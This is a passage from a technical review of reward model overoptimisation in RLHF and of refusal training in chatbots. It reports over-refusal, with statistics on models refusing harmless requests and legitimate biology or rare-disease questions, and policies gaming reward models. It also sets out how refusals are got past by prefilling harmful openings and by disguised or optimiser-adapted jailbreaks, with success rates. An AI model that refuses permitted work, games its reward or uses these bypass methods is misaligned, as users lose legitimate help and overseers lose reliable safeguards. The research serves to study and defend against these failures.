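*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard measurements of this effect. Checking true quality at many stages of training would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the policy's replies had improved.

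The experiments used two optimisation methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the initial policy generates n replies and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The resulting policy has a KL divergence from the initial policy of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and usually moves it much further.

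Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the early policy, and R(d) the average gain in gold score. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results for n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

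Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern as typical of RLHF training runs, in which the training reward climbs while results on other evaluations peak and decline.

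Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxy substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times instead of once did not. The KL penalty only stopped the policy sooner and didn't make the proxy more useful at a given distance from the early policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

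A policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, and both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence. But Gao and colleagues thought these GPT-3-generation models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the curves might no longer fit policies that could.

### Noise as a rival explanation

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores produces overestimates even if every reply comes from the distribution the reward model was trained on, as in the earlier example of a hundred equally good actions. An overestimate therefore doesn't prove that the reply was unlike the training data.

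Suppose that true quality varies between replies with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model adds independent, normally distributed noise of the same size. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality of a reply is then its score (measured from the average) multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

which is one half here. The best-scoring of 1,000 replies has an average score of about 4.6, so its average true quality is about 2.3. The reward model overrates the chosen reply by 2.3 points without any distribution shift.

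With noise of this kind, a higher score still means a better reply on average. Picking the highest-scoring reply from 1,000 instead of 10 raises true quality from about 1.1 to 2.3. This kind of noise can therefore explain why true quality rises less than the score, but not why true quality eventually falls. A fall requires either a different kind of noise, such as rare but enormous errors, or a change in the relation between score and quality.

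Gao and colleagues think distribution shift causes most of the fall. Their example, like Zhao's, is a proxy that has learned to reward length. The policy writes longer answers to score higher, and eventually they are so long that extra length no longer helps. They infer the cause of the fall from the shape of the curves, since they didn't separately measure the proxy's accuracy on the optimised policy's replies.

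In best-of-n, the early policy writes every candidate, so the shift is towards replies that are rare but not of a new kind. The 90,000 training comparisons contain 180,000 replies, of which about 180 would be in the top thousandth by score and only three in the top sixty-thousandth. The proxy therefore has very few examples of the replies that a wide search selects, and fitting the many ordinary replies may have made it less accurate on these.

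### Why unlimited early data may not be enough

Ackermann and colleagues argue that collecting more comparisons from the early policy can fail even with unlimited data, which would mean that the rarity of high-scoring replies is not the only problem.

A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the replies in the data. As comparisons of the early policy's replies accumulate, training converges on the parameters that give the lowest average error on those replies. These generally differ from the parameters that give the lowest average error on the current policy's replies, which are the ones needed to optimise it further.

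Suppose the true quality of an answer x hundred words long is 4x − x², which is highest at 200 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. If nearly all the early policy's answers have between 50 and 150 words, the best-fitting line slopes upwards by about 2 points per hundred words, and adding a million more of these answers won't change that. A policy trained on this line will write longer and longer answers. Once its answers have 250 to 350 words, the best-fitting line for them slopes downwards by 2 points per hundred words, so the reward model now gives the higher score to the worse of two typical answers.

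The argument depends on the reward model being too simple. A model that could also fit parabolas would learn the correct curve from the early answers and remain accurate at 300 words. With unlimited data, then, the loss of accuracy requires both a model that is too simple and a shift in the policy. The simple model also makes errors on the early policy's answers, but training has made those errors as small as it can.

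There is some evidence that small models make this kind of mistake more often. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, presumably because training exploited other errors instead. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

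Ackermann and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy directly in a toy task that used two-dimensional actions instead of text replies. Their reward model had only four hidden units. It ranked most pairs of actions correctly at first, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. They did not publish a similar measurement for language models, so the evidence there comes from the quality of the final policy.

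### Reweighting the early comparisons

The remedy they propose is importance weighting. It suits language models unusually well because a language model gives every possible reply some probability, however small, so no weight requires division by zero. Developers can also calculate the probabilities exactly. The weight for a pair of replies is

w = [π(a) π(b)] / [π₁(a) π₁(b)],

where π is the current policy and π₁ the early one. The method trains the policy for a while, retrains the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights, and repeats. It needs no new replies or human labels. Three rounds took 653 minutes of computing, compared with 549 for ordinary training.

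The table shows how often a gold reward model scored the trained policy's reply above a reference reply. The ordinary method is PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for every model except the largest, where it is GRPO, a similar algorithm.

| Language model and task | Ordinary training (%) | Reweighted, three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 75.4 |
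| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three training runs and the others come from one run each. The gains are large for summaries and small for chatbots. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

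The weights may account for little of this improvement. Multiplying probability ratios over a long reply gives enormous or tiny numbers, so Ackermann and colleagues limited them. They put a mixture of the two policies in the denominator, which stops the ratio from exceeding 10, then raised the result to the power 0.001. No weight can then exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair of replies that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely, and should therefore count for almost nothing, still gets a weight of about 0.9, so the retrained reward model learns from nearly the same data as before.

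After each round, their method also resets the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the early one, which lets the policy move further. In a separate set of single runs, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain from the full method, which reached 71.7%. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

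The remaining four points might come from the slight reweighting or just from retraining the reward model. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may make somewhat different errors, and would then penalise tricks the policy had learned to exploit the first. The experiments don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would separate these explanations. The researchers also tried much stronger weights, using a power of 0.03 and no mixture. After two rounds the win rate was 72.2%, against 74.4% with their usual setting and 64.4% for ordinary training. If the weights caused most of the gain, we would expect their strength to matter more.

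These experiments support the view that a fixed reward model becomes unreliable as the policy changes, but they are weaker evidence that importance weighting can restore its accuracy.

### How much a set of comparisons can teach

A recent theory puts a limit on what any method could achieve with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, imagine a large collection of possible replies. The quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any prompt, each reply has a probability p of being a suitable candidate. Developers compare M pairs of replies before they know the prompt, and the policy then picks a reply. If its KL divergence from a policy that knows nothing about quality is at most K, its expected gain is at most

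σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part of the formula that depends on data comes from three steps.

1. The comparisons depend only on the qualities of the replies in them. Since qualities are independent, a reply that nobody has compared has the same expected quality after the comparisons as before, and choosing it gains nothing on average.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and on average at most 2pM of those are candidates for a given prompt.
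3. Even a policy that knew the exact quality of N candidates could gain only about σ√(2 log N) by choosing the best of them.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, 2pM is 6,000. The gain is then at most √(2 log 6,001), or about 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to only 4.7. These limits apply when the policy is allowed to move far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, that takes a KL divergence of about 8.7 nats, which best-of-n sampling reaches at roughly 16,000 candidates. Below 8.7 nats, the KL divergence sets a tighter limit, which more comparisons don't raise. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow in proportion to log(pM).

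The limit can be far above what the comparisons allow. With 300,000 comparisons, developers could compare every pair in a group of 774 replies and so rank the whole group. About eight of those replies would be candidates for any given prompt, and the best of eight is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If developers instead compared 300,000 separate pairs, they would know only which reply won each pair. Within the theory, the best policy would then pick any suitable winner, for an expected gain of 0.56 standard deviations, and more pairs would hardly change this.

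Because the theory assumes independence, the comparisons also give no information about replies outside them. A real reward model can learn from one polite, accurate answer that another polite, accurate answer is probably good. Aouad and colleagues' experiments depend on this generalisation, because they tested reward models on replies to 128 prompts that were absent from the training data, and nobody had compared those replies. The theory makes more sense if we treat each "reply" as a kind of reply. It then implies that a reward model has no information about kinds that are missing from its data, which is the same point as Zhao's proof about situations that never occur in training.

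In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters acted as the gold model, and smaller ones learned from M of its judgements, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each smaller model, the researchers found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a formula in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one in log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to separate them, though √(log M) fitted the larger models better. Formulas in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. The experiments are therefore good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact law. The theory doesn't explain the exact law in this setting either, because the experiments compared separate pairs.

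The law limits how much a policy can gain, but it doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak. A policy that used the comparisons perfectly would never do worse with a larger KL budget, because it could leave part of the budget unused. Quality falls when a reward model confidently gives replies high scores that its data don't justify.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

All the comparisons in that theory are chosen in advance. Developers can instead pause optimisation partway, collect comparisons of the current policy's replies, retrain the reward model and continue. This is the counterpart of DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that a half-trained driver reaches. It is much safer for a chatbot than for a car, because a person can reject a bad reply before anyone relies on it. Each round requires new human judgements.

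Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, covering a total distance d in k equal rounds gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The added term, βd log k, grows more slowly with each round. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. Fresh comparisons don't change the α term, so they don't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise.

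*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled them. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score shrank from round to round, but a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. For most versions of the method, improvements faded after the third round, roughly as Gao and colleagues' formula would suggest.

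Wolf and colleagues tested training the reward model on all the accumulated comparisons, on a sample of constant size, and on only the newest. Training on all of them worked best, especially when the policy was between 50 and 200 nats from its starting point. But by the fourth round this reward model had four times as much data, so its advantage may come from quantity alone. They connect it with the known benefit of larger datasets.

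Training only on the newest comparisons gives a fairer test of the distribution-shift explanation, because the reward model then has the same amount of data in every round. The prompts are also the same, so the comparisons differ mainly in which policy wrote the replies. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. In the fourth, which used comparisons from a more recent policy, it stayed positive. This supports the explanation that the first reward model failed because its comparisons came from the wrong policy.

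The policy's starting point in each round also mattered, and restarting from the early policy every time was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round were hard to correct once they had overoptimised, even with a better reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety, because reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward when a policy writes nearly the same reply every time. Starting from a blend of earlier policies worked better than continuing from the previous round, but it could not correct the worst cases.

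Gao and colleagues' formula describes rounds that each continue from the last, the setup that did badly in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. The results probably differ because of when the rounds stop. In the formula, each round covers only a short distance, so the policy may get fresh comparisons before it passes the peak. Wolf and colleagues gave every round 6,000 training steps, which was enough for the first policy to overoptimise. Fresh data can correct the reward model, but the policy may already have lost the ability to write good replies.

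### Policies that shape their own training data

When the current policy supplies the comparisons, it also influences what the reward model will learn next. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by retraining. They show that a policy which took the response into account would maximise an effective reward with two parts:

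effective reward = current score + effect of this reply on future scores.

Ordinary RLHF uses only the current score. To see what the second part does, suppose that people can report the true quality U of each reply, and that the reward model minimises its squared error. The second part is then

−c (r − U),

where r is the current score and c measures how strongly retraining on this reply changes the policy's average score. For typical replies, c is positive. If a reply has a true quality of 1 and a score of 3, and c is 0.5, its effective reward is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. The policy has less reason to write an overrated reply because people's labels will soon lower the scores of replies like it. For underrated replies, the second part is positive.

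Gauthier and colleagues use the term *alignment collapse* for a failure of ordinary repeated RLHF in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model and retraining on the resulting replies reinforces those errors. This is surprising at first, because honest labels on an overrated reply ought to correct its score. In their small experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Ackermann and colleagues' argument requires the same condition.

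Fresh labels may not be enough to correct the straight-line model of answer length. After the policy has moved to answers of about 300 words, a line fitted only to those answers slopes downwards. If the policy then trains on that line for a long time, its answers will become far too short, and the next line will slope upwards again. Fitting a line to the early and late answers together gives a flat line, which stops the swings but doesn't identify 200 words as the best length. The straight-line model is still good enough if developers retrain it after every small change in the policy, because the slope reaches zero at 200 words.

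Gauthier and colleagues propose a remedy called foresighted policy optimisation, which adds an approximation of the missing second part to the policy's training. They report that it prevented collapse in controlled tests and produced better-aligned replies in an RLHF experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The theory assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution, which is not generally true of neural networks. It also assumes that the reward model trains almost to completion between policy updates.

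A possible drawback of the method is that the foresighted policy is still optimised for high scores from the future reward model rather than for true quality. With honest labels and a capable reward model, the best way to score highly is to write good replies. If the reward model can't represent true quality, the policy might instead produce replies that distort retraining in its favour. Gauthier and colleagues note that a reply earns a bonus if producing it pushes the reward model to overestimate that reply. They claim only that foresight *can* improve alignment where ordinary RLHF collapses.

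This feedback resembles that in Valdrighi and colleagues' example, where a lender could not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. But RLHF developers can get labels for any reply, including replies the current policy no longer produces, and they can keep the old comparisons. That probably explains part of the benefit Wolf and colleagues found in training on all the data.

### Whether safety is a special weakness

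The selection effect also suggests a prediction about safety. If the early policy rarely writes dangerous replies, few comparisons will include one, so the reward model should be worse at recognising danger than at, for example, judging the quality of a summary.

None of these experiments tests that prediction. Ackermann and colleagues trained on summaries and short chatbot requests. About a third of Aouad and colleagues' training prompts concerned coding, smaller shares concerned mathematics and creative writing, and more than half had no recorded topic. Their results don't separate dangerous replies from merely unhelpful ones. Every study also used a model as the judge. If the gold model misjudged dangerous replies, the reward model would learn the same mistake from its labels, and the final evaluation would not reveal it.

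Comparing a reward model's accuracy on safety with its accuracy on other subjects would be only a first step, because subjects differ in difficulty. An obviously dangerous request may be much easier to judge than a subtle mathematical error, so a reward model could do well on safety with few training examples, or badly on mathematics with many. A fixed set of test replies also measures accuracy before optimisation, while overoptimisation depends on the replies the policy writes afterwards.

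A better test would be to train two reward models on the same number of comparisons, with dangerous replies common in one set and rare in the other. Researchers would then optimise a policy against each model and have people judge the policies' replies. If missing examples are the cause, the policy whose reward model was trained on few dangerous replies should write more dangerous replies that the model rates highly, and the difference between the two policies should grow as they move away from their starting point.

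## Refusal training and the requests and replies it leaves out

Developers teach a chatbot to decline dangerous requests by training it on such requests paired with refusals. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a request x and a refusal made of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, the usual training minimises

−Σ log π(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal. Many developers then use RLHF, or *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on a good and a bad reply to the same request and makes the good one relatively more probable.

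Unlike a robot's fall, a harmful request is easy to produce and hurts nobody if only the model reads it, so developers write many of them for refusal data. The data may still lack replies that have already begun to go wrong, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and harmful requests in an unfamiliar form.

### Replies that have already begun to go wrong

In ordinary refusal data, every refusal starts with the first word of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines what models learn from this. The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chatbot from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same instructions. When the researchers began the reply with a short refusal and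 let the base model continue, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed by teaching it only how to begin one.

To check whether this had happened, they took a harmful answer to each instruction and compared the two models' predictions at every token. The KL divergence between the predictions was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chatbot continued it much as the base model would.

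Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a harmful opening from 50% to 0.1%, but the model still completes 90% of the answers that begin that way. The overall rate of harmful answers falls from 45% to 0.09%, and the model will look very safe in an ordinary test. But if something other than the model supplies the opening, the rate is still 90%. Some services let users write the start of a reply. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chatbot's reply was harmful 42.1% of the time.

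Neither of the usual sources of training data covers this case. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings to penalise. As with the reinforcement learning agents, failures disappear from the data as the policy improves.

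Qi and colleagues added the missing cases to the training data as *recovery examples*, in which a harmful request is followed by the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then by a refusal. They built these from 256 sets, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was between 1 and 100. They also included harmless requests with the chatbot's original answers, to keep its other behaviour mostly unchanged. The recovery examples are artificial, like Pomerleau's shifted camera images.

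The table shows the share of replies to the 330 instructions that were harmful, before and after this training, for each of several ways of getting past a refusal.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 10 tokens supplied | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Text found by automated search added to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |
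| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model became only slightly less helpful. In a general test, a judge preferred 49.5% of its replies to those of an older model, down from 51.8%.

The first three rows test cases very close to the training examples, since the supplied openings are all shorter than 100 tokens. The last two are better evidence that the training generalised, because it included no examples of either method. The comparison is with the original chatbot, so some of the benefit could come from extra safety training of any kind. But the chatbot had already completed its safety training, and a couple of hundred more ordinary refusals seem unlikely to have had this effect.

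### Whether the objective is to blame

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the training signal from each token, which is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02, the signal is 0.98. If a later word has a probability of 0.95, because the model can already continue a refusal, the signal is only 0.05. Training therefore changes the opening most, even if the refusals in the data are hundreds of tokens long.

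They prove a version of this for a base model that gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of its predictions at those tokens, which determines how far training moves them, is initially at most a constant times √(2ε). In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around one half. The bound is uninformative at that level, so the later signal is weaker but not negligible. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to a training signal that weakens over the course of the reply.

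This account explains why long refusals teach little beyond their opening, but missing data still seems to be the main cause. Even a strong signal from the later words of a refusal would teach the model how to continue refusals, not how to abandon a harmful answer. When Qi and colleagues kept the usual objective but changed the data, most of the error went away.

The training procedure also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as standard DPO did. The effect was still 2.7 times as strong between tokens 20 and 100 of the reply. DPO data already contain whole harmful replies, as the rejected half of each pair, so a lack of harmful text can't have limited the standard method.

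Models may not need to learn much to close this gap. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens a chatbot's reply into the middle of harmful replies and examined the model's internal state at that point. The further the reply had gone, the more clearly that state distinguished harmful text from harmless text. If a model already detects the harm and only fails to stop, 256 examples could plausibly help a lot.

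Researchers still treat shallow refusal as the normal condition of language models. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) trains a model to assess a request before it commits to a decision. The effect of training then spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. The safety of a reply therefore still depends heavily on this early decision, although training also made the text after it more resistant.

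### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

A model trained on the word "kill" only in requests it should refuse may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this kind of error. It has 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous requests, in ten types that include figures of speech, video games and historical events. It also has 200 unsafe questions, which the researchers made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. Three of the researchers marked the replies by hand.

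| Model | Safe questions fully refused (%) | Safe questions partly refused (%) | Unsafe questions fully refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0 | 15.6 | 97.5 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 97.5 |

Röttger and colleagues attribute the wrongful refusals to *lexical overfitting*, in which a model reacts to particular words instead of the whole question. They suspect that words such as "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous requests in Llama 2's safety training data. They couldn't check because Meta had not published the data.

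They also point out that Llama 2 was ten times the size of Mistral's model and refused far more safe questions, so a lack of capacity is probably not the cause. This is weak evidence, since Mistral deliberately left its model unmoderated, and a model that answers most dangerous questions will also answer safe ones. The two Llama 2 rows are more informative. Removing the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) cut full refusals of safe questions from 38% to 14%, with no change in the model or its training data. Llama 2 could evidently distinguish many of those safe questions from dangerous ones, but its instructions caused it to refuse them anyway.

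XSTest soon became too easy for the best models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process, using one language model to write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones, and three others to vote on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 harmless requests, including a hard subset of about 1,000. *OR-Bench* also included 600 harmful requests and tested 32 models. The models that refused more of the harmful requests also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. We would expect this if developers were mostly making models more or less cautious without improving their ability to tell the two kinds of request apart.

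Larger models did better in some families and worse in others. On the hard subset, refusals rose from 87% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 96% for the largest, but fell from 69% for the smaller Llama 3 model to 38% for the larger. For Llama 3.1, they were 31% at 8 billion parameters, 3% at 70 billion and 6% at 405 billion. At 70 billion parameters, the rate dropped from 96% to 3% in two generations, which suggests that training matters much more than size. But the hard subset consists of requests that at least three leading models had refused, so these rates overstate refusals in ordinary use. This selection may also make models that played no part in it look better than they are.

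### Pairs that differ only in what is asked

A September 2026 study, *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues), tested whether better data can do more than move the threshold. The researchers wanted a chatbot that would answer factual questions about politics but refuse to write propaganda or targeted persuasion. They first trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, only on about 40,000 political requests that it should refuse. Its refusals of such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. On three general tests of harmful behaviour that were not part of the training, unsafe replies fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But on XSTest, refusals of safe questions rose from 2% to 74%.

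The researchers then built pairs of requests about the same event or institution, one asking for an explanation and the other for persuasion. For instance, one might ask what a border agency did under a refugee policy, and the other for a text condemning the agency. They added about 5,000 of the harmless requests, with answers, to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs.

The share of harmless requests that the model refused fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and the share of harmful requests that it refused fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. It answered 443 more harmless requests and 64 more that it should have refused. The gap between the two refusal rates widened from 59 to 84 percentage points. If the model had only become more lenient, both rates would have fallen without the gap widening so much, so it had become better at telling the requests apart.

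Another comparison is close to a fair test of the missing-data explanation. Both versions of each model had already trained on 5,000 general harmless requests with answers, and one version also trained on the harmless halves of 5,000 matched pairs. All figures are percentages of requests refused.

| Model | Harmless halves, without pair data → with | Harmful halves, without → with | XSTest safe questions, without → with |
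|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0 → 4.6 | 90.6 → 87.8 | 13.2 → 13.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.0 → 28.7 | 85.3 → 81.0 | 18.0 → 19.2 |

With general harmless data alone, Qwen still refused more than half of the harmless political requests. Adding the pair data almost eliminated those refusals but did not improve its results on XSTest. This is good evidence that the errors near this boundary came from a lack of training examples there. It also shows that the remedy is local, so a developer would need new pairs for every sensitive subject. López-Ávila and colleagues tested only one. The same generator produced the training and test pairs, so the improvement would probably be smaller on real users' questions.

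The replies matter as well as the missing requests. In another comparison, the researchers kept the general harmless requests almost unchanged but replaced answers from an outside dataset with answers that Qwen had written itself and a classifier had checked. Refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but unsafe replies rose modestly. Since the requests barely changed, the improvement must come from the answers. Copying another model's style may have disturbed Qwen's usual behaviour.

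*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead changes the objective, rewarding the model for helpful answers to harmless requests and using a second model as a judge to discourage refusals. Training still requires harmless requests, and if none of them lie near the boundary, the new reward will rarely apply there.

López-Ávila and colleagues also found a selection effect in the refusal data. Like many developers, they had the model generate its own refusals and used a classifier to discard any reply that wasn't a refusal. With a single attempt per request, this removed 8,009 harmful requests, or 19.88% of the total. The model had failed to refuse these requests even when told to, so they may well be the ones it most needed to train on. Repeated attempts with firmer instructions reduced the loss to 79 requests. They do not claim that models trained on the fuller data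 performed better overall, so the harm from losing those requests is still unknown.

### Wrongful refusals in current models

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran thousands of harmless requests from published collections on six commercial models. The models now answer nearly everything in the classic tests, so those tests no longer reveal much.

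In biology, however, refusals are still common. *RefusalBench* (May 2026) includes requests written to be legitimate research questions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of them, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 3.8%. Any of these companies could easily write additional harmless biology questions for training, so differences this large probably reflect how much risk each company will accept. Caution alone can't explain GPT-5.5's results, because a cautious model would refuse a larger share of the borderline requests than of the legitimate ones, and GPT-5.5 refused a smaller share (51.9%). It seems to have judged some legitimate requests to be riskier than some borderline ones.

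It is also getting harder to tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about rare diseases, while three other models refused none. Every refusal was an empty reply, blocked before the model wrote anything, which suggests that a separate classifier screened the request.

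*GlobeBench* (October 2026) tested how well models simulate environments in text and found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each refused about 41% of tasks. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 tasks involving code but only 11 of 334 involving games. These counts don't show whether refusal training, a classifier or both caused the refusals.

### The same harmful request in an unfamiliar form

A model may refuse a plain request but comply when someone presents the same request as part of a story or a game. Researchers call this a jailbreak. If the refusal data contain mostly plain requests, they don't cover the disguised version, even though its purpose is the same.

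*Consistency training* trains a model to respond the same way to a plain request and a disguised version of it. In the older form, the model writes a refusal to the plain request, and developers train it to copy that refusal in response to the disguised version. In May 2026, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a variant that uses no fixed replies (*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*).

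1. They make two copies of the model. One, the teacher, never changes. The other is the student.
2. The student receives the disguised request and writes a reply.
3. The teacher receives the plain request and calculates how probable each token of the student's reply would be as a response to it.
4. Training makes the student less likely to write tokens that the teacher finds improbable, and the cycle repeats with new replies.

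For each token yₜ, the quantity that training reduces is

δₜ = log π_student(yₜ | disguised request, reply so far) − log π_teacher(yₜ | plain request, reply so far).

Suppose the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and begins its reply with it, while the teacher gives that word a probability of 0.001. Then δ is log 600, or about 6.4, which pushes the student strongly away from "Sure". The average of δ over the student's own replies is a KL divergence. As with DAgger in driving, the corrections apply to situations that the learner itself has reached.

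Han and colleagues trained three small models on 100 harmful requests, each with a disguised version, and tested them on other requests. In the first test, the disguises came from a fixed collection. In the second, another language model learned by trial and error to find disguises that worked on each model, with up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which a disguise succeeded.

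| Model | Test | No consistency training | Copying fixed refusals | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed disguises | 31.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Adapted disguises | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed disguises | 37.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Adapted disguises | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fixed disguises | 36.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adapted disguises | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

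A hundred pairs were enough for the fixed disguises under either method. The models could already refuse the plain requests but lacked examples connecting the disguised form to the plain one. Before training, the 20-billion-parameter model was about as vulnerable as the 4-billion-parameter one, so size made no visible difference, though all three models are small by current standards.

Qwen3-4B, trained to copy refusals, made no errors on the fixed collection of disguises but failed on 16.9% of requests when an optimiser adapted the disguises to its weaknesses. Copying refusals and on-policy training used the same pairs of requests, so a lack of pairs can't explain why on-policy training did so much better.

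On-policy training also produced much more data than the copying method, so its better results may not be due to the objective alone. For Qwen3-4B, it generated 8 replies to each of 100 requests in each of 18 passes, or 14,400 replies. The copying method had one refusal per request, repeated over five passes. A version that copied thousands of varied refusals would help to separate the effect of more replies from the effect of correcting the student's own replies.

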